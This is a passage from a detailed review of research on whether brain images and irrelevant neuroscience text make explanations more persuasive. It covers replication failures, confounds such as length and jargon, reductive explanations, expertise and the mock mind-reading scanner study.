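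In the first experiment, 180 people read three invented research descriptions, each four or five sentences long. In one, obese people were more likely than thin people to choose snacks now over money later, and had less activity in a brain area associated with impulse control when they saw pictures of food. The description's conclusion was that obese people have more trouble resisting the urge to eat. Readers saw a brain scan, a stock photograph or a bar chart beside each description, with the same caption whichever image they saw.

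For Experiments 2 and 3, Hook and Farah switched to real news stories of about 400 words, on food cravings, bullies and parents' love for babies. They hoped that more emotional topics would strengthen the effect. They also asked readers whether they agreed with each article's conclusion, instead of asking about reasoning, to match McCabe and Castel's Experiment 3 more closely.

| Average rating | Experiment 1 (0–100): scan / photo / chart | Experiment 2 (five-point scale): scan / photo | Experiment 3 (five-point scale): scan / photo / chart |
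|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning made sense, or agree with conclusion | 77.6 / 71.8 / 74.6 | 3.75 / 3.80 | 3.72 / 3.74 / 3.67 |
| Interesting | 78.1 / 70.4 / 69.7 | 3.60 / 3.46 | 3.65 / 3.61 / 3.64 |
| Worthy of funding | 53.7 / 46.0 / 40.8 | 3.03 / 2.85 | 3.12 / 3.13 / 3.06 |
| Innovative | 54.9 / 49.1 / 42.4 | 3.22 / 3.04 | Not asked |
| Surprising | 39.0 / 41.6 / 34.7 | 2.47 / 2.30 | Not asked |

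In Experiment 1, readers found the research more interesting with a scan than with a photograph or a chart. They also rated it more innovative and more worthy of funding with a scan than with a chart, but not significantly more so than with a photograph. The scan group also gave the highest average rating for reasoning, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.19). With about 60 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more, so it could not rule out the effects that McCabe and Castel had reported.

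None of these advantages reappeared in Experiments 2 and 3. The 194 people in Experiment 2 rated the scan version slightly higher for interest, innovation and funding, but the differences were not significant, and they agreed slightly less with its conclusions. In Experiment 3, the largest of the three with 614 people, average ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point between illustrations.

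The result for innovation is less settled than the others. The significant difference in Experiment 1 was between scans and bar charts, and Hook and Farah never repeated that comparison. Experiment 2 asked about innovation but had no bar charts, and Experiment 3 had bar charts but did not ask about innovation. The change from a few sentences to a full news story might also matter, since a picture could have more influence when there is less to read.

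The later experiments are more informative about agreement, the measure closest to the original claim. In Experiment 3, the difference between scans and photographs had a *d* of about −0.03, with an interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.17. This excludes an effect as large as 0.40 but not one of 0.13. Any extra information in the scans should have made them more persuasive, so the lack of a difference is stronger evidence against a brain-image effect. However, every reader saw some kind of picture, so Hook and Farah's experiments can compare brain scans only with other pictures, not with plain text.

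Hook and Farah also tested a popular explanation for why brain scans fascinate people. Paul Bloom and others had suggested that people intuitively think of the mind as separate from the body, a view called dualism, and are therefore amazed to see love or temptation light up in the brain. If so, brain scans should impress dualists more than people who think the mind is entirely physical. Hook and Farah measured these beliefs with a questionnaire and found no such difference in any experiment. In the two later experiments, dualists agreed less with the articles' conclusions, whichever picture they saw.

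### What "failed to replicate" means here

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, ran four more experiments that found no brain-image effect. Some were direct replications of the 2008 work and others were conceptual replications. Nick Schweitzer, of Arizona State University, had earlier expected to find the effect in mock trials. When it did not appear, Schweitzer went back to the experiments that had started the idea.

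ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'* quotes Schweitzer as "certain that those researchers reported what they found", referring to McCabe and Castel. The later results don't contradict the original data, because the wide interval around McCabe and Castel's 0.40 includes 0.13. Readers who had considered the whole interval would have been less surprised by the later results.

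A small effect is still possible despite the failed replications. At the top of Michael and colleagues' interval, a brain picture raises agreement by 0.14 points, or about 5% of the length of the scale. In a comment under Neurocritic's post, Farah and Hook accepted that a very small or fragile effect might exist, but concluded that it was "either nonexistent or negligibly small" and that a powerful effect was extremely unlikely. Their conclusion seems right for ratings of articles about brain research. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that brain pictures overwhelm readers' critical judgement.

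Schweitzer and colleagues suggested that the effect had been real in 2008 and had faded as people saw more neuroscience. Stephan Schleim, another commenter on the post, pointed to the growing number of critical reports about fMRI. This explanation is difficult to refute because nobody can now test the readers of 2007. But a small original sample explains the same results without any change in the public, and Michael and colleagues' finding about neuroscience text is evidence against a general change.

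Ratings may also miss some kinds of influence. When Neurocritic asked Weisberg about the null results, Weisberg was happy to be proved wrong about images but suggested that, even if images do not make research more credible, they might affect whether people want to read an article about it or fund it. Hook and Farah partly addressed this by asking about interest and funding. But calling research interesting takes less effort than choosing to read about it, and none of these experiments measured that choice.

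The psychologist Jason Zevin wrote that the effect seemed "both real, and hard to produce in the lab". Farah and Hook answered, "Could be, but what makes you think so?" Their reply is fair, because someone who dismisses each failed experiment as the wrong test believes in the power of brain pictures without experimental evidence, as most people did before 2008. In a news item by Munoz (2013) for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Farah still saw plenty of reason to worry about the public's scientific literacy, but was "reassured" about brain images.

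### When a brain picture did make a difference

The fifth experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues did find an effect. They used conditions that seemed likely to produce one: weak arguments, little neuroscience vocabulary, and a realistic three-dimensional brain image of the kind that had done well in Keehner and colleagues' study. Participants read two invented research summaries, one with the image and one without.

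People rated the second summary's reasoning higher than the first's when the brain image came with the second (*d* = 0.5), but the image made no difference when it came with the first (*d* = −0.02). Schweitzer told ASU News that brain images "aren't particularly persuasive unless you have something to compare them to".

*Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias* (Hafdahl, 2016), a thesis from Schweitzer's laboratory, describes this as a possible contrast effect, in which something seems better because it appears next to something worse. Readers can compare an article's illustration with a plainer one they have just seen, but they have no such comparison when they read only one article.

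But a simple contrast effect should work in both orders, and people who saw the brain image first were not disappointed by the plain summary that followed. Perhaps a brain image seems special only to readers who have already seen a summary without one. Or adding a picture to the second of two similar texts may have hinted at the experiment's purpose, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

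Comparison could also help explain some of the earlier positive results. In McCabe and Castel's first two experiments and in Keehner and colleagues' study, each reader saw several articles with different illustrations. Michael and colleagues similarly suggest that seeing five brain images in a row encouraged Keehner and colleagues' readers to judge by how easy each image was to take in. But comparison can't explain McCabe and Castel's largest effect, which came from Experiment 3, where each student read only one article. Chance remains the best explanation for that result.

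Ordinary readers rarely get such a comparison, but jurors might, because opposing experts can present the same kind of evidence in different forms. Hafdahl tested this with mock jurors and got mixed results.

The public radio station KNKX (2013) concluded from Schweitzer and colleagues' work that researchers should ask when and why brain images persuade, instead of whether they do. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* makes a similar point using older research on persuasion. How much a picture matters probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether readers are willing and able to think the message through.

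Michael and colleagues' data don't support the idea that brain pictures work best on careless readers, who rely on appearances instead of following the argument. Between 24% and 31% of their online participants failed the attention check, and the pooled effect fell from 0.07 to 0.04 points when the researchers included these people. This is only a rough check, because people who were barely reading may not have looked at the picture either.

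In *Extending the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations effect to popular articles*, Im, Varma and Varma (2017) found an effect when readers could not compare versions. They showed 320 people recruited on Mechanical Turk articles about what psychological findings mean for education. In *The public find articles about education more convincing*, Jarrett (2018) describes one article of about 250 words explaining that people remember the answers to trivia questions better when they are curious.

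Im and colleagues used four versions of each article. The first described only the psychology. The second added a sentence about the brain, for example that curiosity went along with activity in areas involved in motivation. The third added a graph to the second version, and the fourth added a brain image instead of the graph. Each participant saw articles of only one type and rated how credible they were.

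The sentence made the articles more credible when it came with a brain image, but not when it appeared alone or with a graph. According to Jarrett, the effect was larger among people who knew more about neuroscience, although even they knew only a modest amount. This fits Michael and colleagues' guess that a brain image helps only readers who can connect it to something they know.

It also makes sense that an effect might appear here but not in the earlier replications. Im and colleagues compared an article with a brain image and its accompanying sentence to one that did not mention the brain, whereas most earlier experiments added a picture to an article already about brain research. Their main comparison therefore changed two things at once. To isolate the picture's effect, they would need to compare the version with the sentence and picture to the version with only the sentence. Only one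 of these versions beat the plain article, but that does not show that the picture had an effect, because the difference between the two versions could still be due to chance.

Jarrett further notes that the version with the brain image was longer than the plain article and more visually interesting than the version with the graph, and either difference may have raised readers' ratings. The brain findings also came from real studies and arguably supported the psychological claims, in which case readers were right to find the articles more credible. Im and colleagues did not test the brain image without text about the brain, so their experiment cannot show whether the image would have had an effect without that text.

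## From 2013: why irrelevant neuroscience text kept raising ratings

The paper by Michael and colleagues contains the strongest evidence against the brain-image effect, but also some of the best early evidence for the seductive allure effect. Besides their ten picture experiments, they ran five experiments with text, using 797 workers on Mechanical Turk. These repeated one comparison from the 2008 study, between circular explanations with and without superfluous neuroscience. Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were on a seven-point scale.

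| Experiment | Participants | Average without neuroscience | Average with neuroscience | Rise (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 4.20 | 4.36 | 0.16 | −0.18 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 148 | 4.08 | 4.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| 3 | 157 | 4.17 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| 4 | 152 | 4.16 | 4.61 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 219 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |

Ratings rose in all five experiments, significantly in four. When these experiments were pooled with the original result, the average rise was 0.40 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That is 6.7% of the scale's length, compared with 2.4% for the brain picture in the same paper.

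The original study raises this average. In the five new experiments alone, ratings rose by about 0.34 points (interval roughly 0.20 to 0.48), compared with 0.89 among the 2008 novices. Part of the difference may come from how people rated the circular explanations without neuroscience. The 2008 novices disliked them, but the online workers rated them slightly above the middle of the scale, so adding neuroscience had less dissatisfaction to remove.

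In the 2008 experiment, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, and the inserted words changed the grammar of some of them. Repeating the experiment would repeat these flaws. The rise in ratings could therefore be real but have little to do with the neuroscience.

### Length and sentence structure

An experimenter can control for length by padding the plain explanation to match the length of the one with neuroscience. But readers may rate the padded explanation lower because the padding is irrelevant, which would exaggerate the effect of neuroscience on ratings. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) padded the plain explanations with superfluous psychology, and also trimmed the neuroscience explanations to the length of the plain ones.

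Their first study had 381 participants, who were either University of Pennsylvania students or Mechanical Turk workers. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat lower numbers for all three of its studies.) Each person rated explanations of four of the 18 original findings. Each person's explanations were all long or all short, and either all or none mentioned the brain.

On a scale from −3 to +3, adding neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and greater length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. Each effect remained when the researchers accounted for the other. The neuroscience explanations in the 2008 study were also longer, and adding the two effects gives about 0.45 points, close to what Michael and colleagues found with texts of that kind. By this rough estimate, length could account for about half of the rise.

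Only the women in the sample preferred longer explanations. They rated long explanations 0.38 on average and short ones −0.03, whereas men rated the two about equally. Weisberg and colleagues could not explain this difference. Gender did not change the effect of neuroscience, which further suggests that the effects of length and neuroscience are separate.

With length controlled, the advantage of text over pictures is smaller. Neuroscience text raised ratings by 0.23 points, a *d* of about 0.13, which is roughly the same as the pooled effect of the brain picture. The two figures are not fully comparable, because participants here rated good and bad explanations of four different findings, which widens the spread of ratings and shrinks *d*.

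The effect also varied between the four findings. It was clear for babies' arithmetic and for gender differences in spatial reasoning, but small and not significant for the "attentional blink", in which people miss the second of two things shown in quick succession. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that the neuroscience in that item was easier to recognize as irrelevant because it had its own sentence. If so, the earlier objection about grammar has some merit, because the neuroscience might work only when it is integrated into the explanation.

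Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had already tested this by putting the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end and leaving the wording of the explanation unchanged. For the curse of knowledge, participants read the same circular explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, followed by a sentence about a neural circuit in the frontal lobes. The added sentence still raised ratings, by 0.88 points among 91 students in the first experiment and by 0.48 points among 90 students in the second.

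The effect therefore does not require a change of grammar. In both experiments, neuroscience also raised ratings of good explanations about as much as those of circular ones, which we would not expect if the objection about grammar were right. However, the size of these effects may be partly due to the within-subjects design, since each student rated explanations both with and without neuroscience.

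### Choosing between two explanations

The 2008 paper proposed that neuroscience masks the faults of a bad explanation. In their second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "Both are equal" as a third option. They used the short versions of the explanations, so length could not affect the choice.

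When neither explanation included neuroscience, people picked the good one over the circular one 63.5% of the time. This fell to 51.7% when only the circular explanation included neuroscience, but was 72.0% when both did.

The last figure fits poorly with the idea of masking. If neuroscience stopped readers from noticing circularity, they should have struggled to choose between two explanations that both included neuroscience, but they did at least as well as with no neuroscience at all. It seems more likely that readers gave an explanation some extra credit for the brain sentence. When both explanations had the sentence, the credit would cancel out, and readers would choose the one with better reasoning.

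The participants' own reasons support this. When asked to justify their choices, many mentioned the brain, and 84% of those who did treated it as a merit. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts". A minority recognized the problem, including an online worker who complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

The drop came mainly from the students. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, adding neuroscience only to the circular explanation made no significant difference compared with leaving it out of both explanations. Students were also about twice as likely as the workers to cite the brain as a reason for favouring an explanation.

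### Technical terms

Readers might be responding to the technical vocabulary that tends to come with neuroscience. Eriksson (2012) had reported that a meaningless equation improved people's opinion of research abstracts. For their third study, Weisberg and colleagues wrote two versions of each neuroscience explanation. The simple one used phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and the technical one used "fMRI scans" and the names of brain regions. Each of the 170 participants saw one version throughout.

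Explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.29, whether or not they used technical terms, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues concluded that any reference to the brain is enough to raise ratings.

The comparison between the two neuroscience versions is fair, but with about 85 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect of jargon. The comparison with plain explanations is weaker because the researchers took the ratings of those explanations from their first study. Unlike people in the first study, those in the third had to justify each rating and pass an attention check, so the groups differed in more than what they read.

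Ten years later, a much larger set of preregistered experiments found that jargon matters under some conditions. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports ratings from 737 people of circular explanations for phenomena such as the flash of light some sweets give off when crushed. The plain version said, in effect, that crushing the sweet can produce light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and release the light as electromagnetic waves.

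Adding jargon to explanations that gave none of the steps between cause and effect raised average satisfaction from 2.8 to about 3.5. Replacing ordinary words with jargon, which kept the explanations the same length, raised it to 3.2. When explanations already gave some or all of the steps, adding jargon did not make them more satisfying, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made them less satisfying.

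Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar words fill it. In a further experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Invented terms, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", had the same effect, so readers cannot have been learning anything from them. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but raised satisfaction only in the circular ones, so respect for the source does not explain the pattern either.

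The idea that neuroscience seems to fill a gap in an explanation is compatible with the 2015 result. Weisberg and colleagues compared technical and ordinary wording about the brain, and readers may take either for the missing step. "A visual area of the brain is active" can seem to explain how something happens just as well as a sentence that names the area. The results of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because their students also gave higher ratings to good explanations when these included neuroscience. Perhaps those explanations, which were only a sentence or two long, still seemed incomplete.

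### The prestige of science

Readers might also rate an explanation higher when it includes anything that sounds like real science. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this by swapping the neuroscience sentence for one from another field. For a finding about mentally rotating objects, the neuroscience sentence reported activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social-science sentence said that industrialisation affects how people perceive complex objects, and the "hard science" sentence linked performance to a gene. Other hard-science sentences came from biology, physics, mathematics and computer science.

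| Experiment | Students | Advantage of neuroscience over no addition (points) | Over social science | Over hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.88 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| 3 | 96 | Not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 108 | Not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In the second experiment, explanations with neuroscience text received higher ratings in every comparison. Since the social-science sentences were of similar length, this is further evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect.

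In the last three experiments, the students also rated each discipline for rigour, prestige and the gap in knowledge between experts and ordinary people. They rated neuroscience highest, with biology, chemistry and genetics not far behind and the social sciences well below. If prestige drove the effect, the hard-science sentences should have raised ratings nearly as much as the neuroscience sentences and much more than the social-science ones. Explanations with hard-science sentences scored 0.20 points higher than those with social-science sentences in the third experiment and slightly lower in the fourth, which the researchers ran online at a different university.

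The sentences might have differed in quality, so the researchers showed them on their own to 39 other students and asked whether each could appear in a textbook or academic publication. The hard-science sentences scored 5.03 out of 7 and the neuroscience sentences scored 4.57, but the difference was not significant.

That check doesn't settle whether the added sentences were equally relevant, since a sentence can be good enough for a textbook and still have little to do with the finding. The neuroscience sentences often described what happened in the participants' brains during the task, while some of the others described something more remote. In an item about interpreting moving shapes, for example, the hard-science sentence gave the mathematical process behind the random motion in the video. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accept that neuroscience may have seemed more relevant, but they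 regard this as part of their explanation, since people who think that the brain runs the mind will find almost any fact about the brain relevant to behaviour. Still, we can't tell from the experiment whether that belief raised the ratings or whether the neuroscience sentences were simply closer to the subject.

The first experiment also tested a brain picture. Unlike the earlier picture experiments, it included a baseline of psychological explanations with no neuroscience. Other explanations came with the neuroscience sentence alone, or with the same sentence and a captioned brain image from a journal article. The sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, and the picture added another 0.05. The paper's figures imply an interval from about −0.17 to 0.27 for the picture, so its effect was at most a fraction of the sentence's. This fits the suggestion that a picture adds little once the text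 has mentioned the brain. Nobody saw a brain image without neuroscience text, so a picture alone might have had some effect, though Fernandez-Duque and colleagues predicted that it would have less than the text.

### The ladder of sciences

People may instead like explanations that appeal to a more basic science, whether or not it is neuroscience. A *reductive explanation* accounts for something in terms of its smaller parts or more fundamental processes, as when a chemist explains a molecule's behaviour by its atoms. Many good explanations are reductive, so it is reasonable to like them, but this preference misleads people when an explanation mentions a more basic science without using it to explain anything.

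In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six fields from social science at the top through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics at the bottom. They chose four findings from each field and wrote good and bad explanations for each finding. One version of each explanation kept to the finding's own field, and the other, reductive version included irrelevant information from the next field down. Physics has no field below it, so its reductive versions mentioned smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The two versions differed in length by at most four words, and experts confirmed that the additions explained nothing.

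The final sample was 259 students and Mechanical Turk workers. Each person rated 12 explanations, either all reductive or all confined to one field. Reductive explanations averaged 1.26 on the scale from −3 to +3, and the others averaged 1.04.

| Finding from | Irrelevant addition from | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | Psychology | Lower (0.90, against 1.13 without it) |
| Psychology | Neuroscience | Higher by about 0.43 points, significant |
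| Neuroscience | Biology | Higher, but short of significance |
| Biology | Chemistry | Higher, but short of significance |
| Chemistry | Physics | Higher, but short of significance |
| Physics | Smaller particles or more basic forces | Higher, but short of significance |

Psychology with neuroscience was the only pair to show a significant rise by itself. That does not establish that it differs from the pairs below it, whose effects all went in the same direction, with *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.10. The only significant difference in effect between neighbouring fields was between psychology and social science. Adding psychology to social science explanations seemed to lower their ratings, and Hopkins and colleagues infer that people dislike explanations at the level of the person. If people preferred reductive explanations in every field, ratings should have risen in social science too.

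Their printed biology example raises a doubt about the materials. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also do it when only other males are nearby. The good explanation is that they are defending territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad explanation mentions mating and leaves aggression out. The reductive addition, identical in both versions, is that "aggressive behavior" goes along with high testosterone. In the bad version, this sentence hints at the right answer, so a reader who rates the explanation higher because of it is not simply being swayed by the mention of chemistry. In biology, reductive information significantly raised ratings only for bad explanations, which is where such a hint would help.

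Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor followed this with a 2016 journal article, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. In a later paper, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they summarised the 2016 result as a preference for irrelevant reductive language across the sciences, somewhat stronger for neuroscience language in psychology. They also described a study designed to avoid the possibility that the added language might really explain something. Instead of showing explanations, they gave 82 people a list of methods, such as analysing neural activity or chemical composition, and asked which would help to answer a scientific question.

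People generally preferred methods from the question's own field. When they had to name the single best method, they chose one from that field 58% of the time and one from a more basic science 39% of the time. They rarely chose methods from much more basic sciences. Among all the methods they considered useful, they included the one that was one level more basic in 54% of cases where it was available, the one two levels more basic in 21%, and the one three levels more basic in 4%.

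Neuroscience did stand out as the most popular choice of best method overall. With questions about neuroscience itself left out, people were also more likely to choose a method from the field one level down for psychology questions than for questions in other fields. Picking a method is a different task from judging a finished explanation, and the researchers think their earlier experiment was closer to how people encounter science in everyday life. But the reductive effect is now in some doubt, since *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce it.

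The preference for explanations from the next level down also helps to reconcile the reductive account with the failure of the hard-science sentences. If people simply preferred more basic sciences, they would find genetics and physics more persuasive than neuroscience. But both are two or more levels below psychology, and people may no longer see how they connect to a psychological finding.

### Mind, body and missing causes

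Dualism, which Hook and Farah had already tested as a reason for the appeal of brain pictures, could also explain the appeal of neuroscience text. Weisberg and colleagues cite a study by Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) as evidence that people are intuitive dualists. Participants imagined a machine that copies a person down to the last cell. They usually said that scars and illnesses would carry over to the copy, but they were less sure about memories and emotions.

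In three experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students a questionnaire on dualism, free will and determinism. They found no link between the students' answers and the appeal of the neuroscience sentences. Hook and Farah had similarly found no link between belief in dualism and the appeal of brain pictures.

The same result also counts against the explanation that Fernandez-Duque and colleagues prefer. If neuroscience appeals to people because they regard the brain as the engine of the mind, those who hold this view most firmly should like the neuroscience sentences most, but they did not. The test was too weak to rule out either idea. With about 100 people, an experiment can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more, and the difference between two averages of a few ratings is a noisy measure of how susceptible someone is to neuroscience text. People may also be dualists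 by intuition while agreeing on a questionnaire that the brain produces thought.

Unlike the other accounts, dualism predicts that irrelevant chemistry should not raise ratings of an explanation in biology, because only psychology deals with the mind. The results from the ladder of sciences count against this prediction, but only weakly, because the effects outside psychology are so uncertain.

The best-supported explanation is that readers mistake the brain sentence for a cause. It explains why plain words about the brain raise ratings as much as technical ones, and why facts from more distant sciences raise them less. Weisberg and colleagues noticed that their stronger items described the brain as doing something, for example that the parietal lobe "governed" the babies' expectations. The experiments on invented jargon show that people can believe an explanation supplies a missing step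 without knowing what the step is.

Researchers don't yet know whether irrelevant neuroscience text raises ratings because of a belief about brains in particular or because people expect the causes of any phenomenon to lie in the next more basic science. The data on psychology fit both explanations. Longer text also raises ratings, but neither length nor altered grammar can account for the whole effect, and the general prestige of science explains little of it.

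### Who is protected

Careful thinkers were no less susceptible. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave their students logic problems and short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. In the second and third experiments, students who did well on such problems tended to be better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they still gave extra credit for neuroscience about as much as everyone else.

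A little training does not clearly help people discount irrelevant neuroscience. Students taking physiological psychology, almost all of them psychology majors, responded to the neuroscience sentences the same way introductory students did. Weisberg and colleagues suspect that introductory teaching may even strengthen the effect, since students who keep hearing that the brain causes behaviour may come to treat any mention of it as a sign of quality. Their own students relied on the brain more than online workers did when choosing between explanations. In the ladder experiment, however, online workers rated bad explanations higher when these contained reductive information (0.99, against 0.52 without it), while students showed no such pattern.

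Advanced training seems more useful. The experts in the 2008 study did not rate explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and they rated good explanations lower. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* also includes a preregistered online study of 430 people with varying expertise, in which superfluous neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

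The 2008 experts were judging material from their own field or one close to it. They may have resisted the irrelevant neuroscience because they knew what activity in the frontal lobes can and cannot explain, or because years of research had made them harder to please in general. If knowledge of the field is what matters, a neuroscientist would be as easily swayed as anyone by irrelevant physics in a chemistry explanation. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested this with 580 people who had graduate-level training in one of the six sciences or in philosophy. Philosophers are a useful comparison because they are trained to judge arguments but don't specialise in any of these sciences. Students who scored higher on the puzzles were better at spotting circular explanations but no more resistant to irrelevant neuroscience, which gives some reason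 to doubt that skill in reasoning is enough.

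## Whether added neuroscience changes understanding, belief and decisions

Most of the experiments so far measured how satisfying readers found an explanation, which doesn't necessarily affect what they believe or do. But a juror who gives a brain scan too much weight may change someone's sentence. Other researchers have therefore studied whether neuroscience changes how well people think they understand something, which claims they accept and what they decide.

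### Felt and tested understanding

Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) concluded that irrelevant neuroscience may create an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. For example, many people feel sure they know how a zip works until they try to explain it step by step. The researchers gave people mock news articles about flawed studies, with or without neuroscience information, and took into account each person's reasoning skills, thinking style and prior beliefs about the claim. According to their abstract, quoted in The Neurocritic's *The Smouldering Glances of Neuroscience Information* (2014), the neuroscience made people think they better understood the mechanism behind the behaviour. It had a smaller effect on how they rated the article and the scientists.

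The added neuroscience seems to have changed readers' opinion of their own understanding more than their opinion of the research. This suggests that it doesn't influence readers mainly by making research look rigorous, because then the ratings of the article and the scientists should have risen most.

People's feeling that they understand more is an illusion only if their actual understanding has not also improved, so researchers need to test what people have learned. Ikeda and colleagues (2013) had participants estimate how well they would understand a topic, read a text about brain-imaging findings, rate how well they had understood it and then take a comprehension test. One experiment compared the text alone with the text plus brain images, and the other compared the text plus bar graphs with the text plus brain images.

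Both times, readers who saw brain images rated their comprehension higher but did no better on the test. Researchers have since found a similar gap between perceived and tested understanding in people who use explanations of AI systems.

*Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* describes a "multimedia heuristic", by which readers assume they will understand a text better if it has an illustration. This could explain why brain images beat plain text, but not why they beat bar graphs, which are also illustrations. The brain images also made the text more credible than the bar graphs did, which did not happen in Hook and Farah's larger experiments. Farah and Hook's earlier objection may apply here, since a brain image can show the location of activity in more detail than a graph can.

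Other things besides neuroscience also make people overrate what they know. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment in which people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". The paper's own finding is that framing a subject in terms of mechanisms can make people feel they understand it less.

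People may also feel that they understand something because they believe experts do. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, a study of expert testimony, about 290 people read about scientific findings. They rated their own understanding at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood the finding, and at 2.70 when told that scientists did not. A sentence about the frontal lobes could have the same effect if readers take it as a sign that somebody has worked out the mechanism. Rhodes and colleagues' results are compatible with this but don't show that it happened.

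### Agreeing with the claim

Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, predicted that people would find neuroscience convincing when it supported their existing opinions and unconvincing when it did not. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*.

In Scurich and Shniderman's first study, 150 Americans on Mechanical Turk gave their views on several social issues and then read a newspaper article about an invented experiment. In that experiment, violent offenders watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement and then had an fMRI scan. In one version of the article, prefrontal activity differed between the two groups, and the lead researcher concluded that the death penalty deters crime. In the other, prefrontal activity did not differ, and the researcher concluded that it does not deter crime. Participants then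 answered ten questions about the quality of the study and about neuroscience in general, and Scurich and Shniderman combined the answers into one score.

Supporters of the death penalty gave higher scores when the scans suggested that it deters crime, and opponents gave higher scores when the scans suggested that it does not (*p* = 0.005 for the interaction). A second study, with 149 people, used an article on whether fetuses feel pain, and the pattern was stronger (*p* < 0.001). Opponents of abortion favoured the study in the article when it found signs of pain, and supporters favoured it when it found none. Overall, neither result received significantly higher scores than the other in either study.

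Neither experiment included a version without neuroscience, which, as Weisberg and colleagues point out, makes it hard to tell what the neuroscience contributed. It might have raised everyone's scores equally, made the two camps disagree more, or done nothing. Testing this would require a similar article in which the researchers reached the same conclusions from, say, crime statistics. Scurich and Shniderman cite a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which students judged ordinary research on deterrence in the same partisan way. People can therefore judge evidence this way without seeing a brain scan, and the paper's data don't establish the "allure" in its title.

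The scores also measured what people thought of the research. Participants gave their views on the death penalty or abortion only before reading, so we don't know whether the article changed those views. It can also be rational to doubt a study because of its result. Someone with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty does not deter crime has some reason to suspect an error in a study that finds it does. Scurich and Shniderman take no position on whether such doubt is rational, but note that it is especially harmful when the original belief is false.

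*Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports a German experiment that measured beliefs about addiction itself. The 2,378 participants saw a text about the neurobiology of addiction, a brain image, both or neither, and then judged how much free will people with an addiction have. Seeing both reduced the power of choice that participants attributed to people addicted to cocaine. The effects were modest, and participants' characteristics, such as education, made more difference. The control group received no information, so a text about the psychology of addiction might have had the same effect. The neuroscience was also relevant to the question, so being influenced by it was not necessarily a mistake.

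### A brain scanner made from a hair dryer

Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, presented neuroscience much more dramatically. They built a mock brain scanner from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of a salon hair dryer, and told 58 undergraduates that it could read minds. Each student thought of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and pocketed the note. The experimenter taped sham electrodes to the student's face while a video of rotating brain slices played. She secretly obtained the answers using a magician's technique, and the computer then displayed them as if it had read them from the student's brain.

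About 76% of the students rated the procedure as believable, meaning at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The sample included 26 students from an advanced course on the strengths and weaknesses of brain imaging. Their professor, Amir Raz, was one of the experimenters and a former professional magician. He had repeatedly taught them that current technology could not read minds and had tested them on it in the final exam. About 65% of them still believed in the machine. These percentages imply that about 84% of the other students did, so the course seems to have helped a little.

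These students saw the machine succeed for themselves, whereas readers of a printed article have to trust someone else's observations. If every number was equally likely, the chance of guessing both numbers correctly was 1 in 81,000, without counting the colour and the country. A machine that could do this without trickery would be very impressive, however shabby it looked. The students overlooked the possibility of a trick, which is a different mistake from accepting a circular explanation because it mentions the frontal lobes.

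The students' ratings support this interpretation. After the computer revealed the answers, the students were more inclined than before to think that the scanner could read even more complex thoughts. The scanner was the same both times, so the demonstration probably caused the change.

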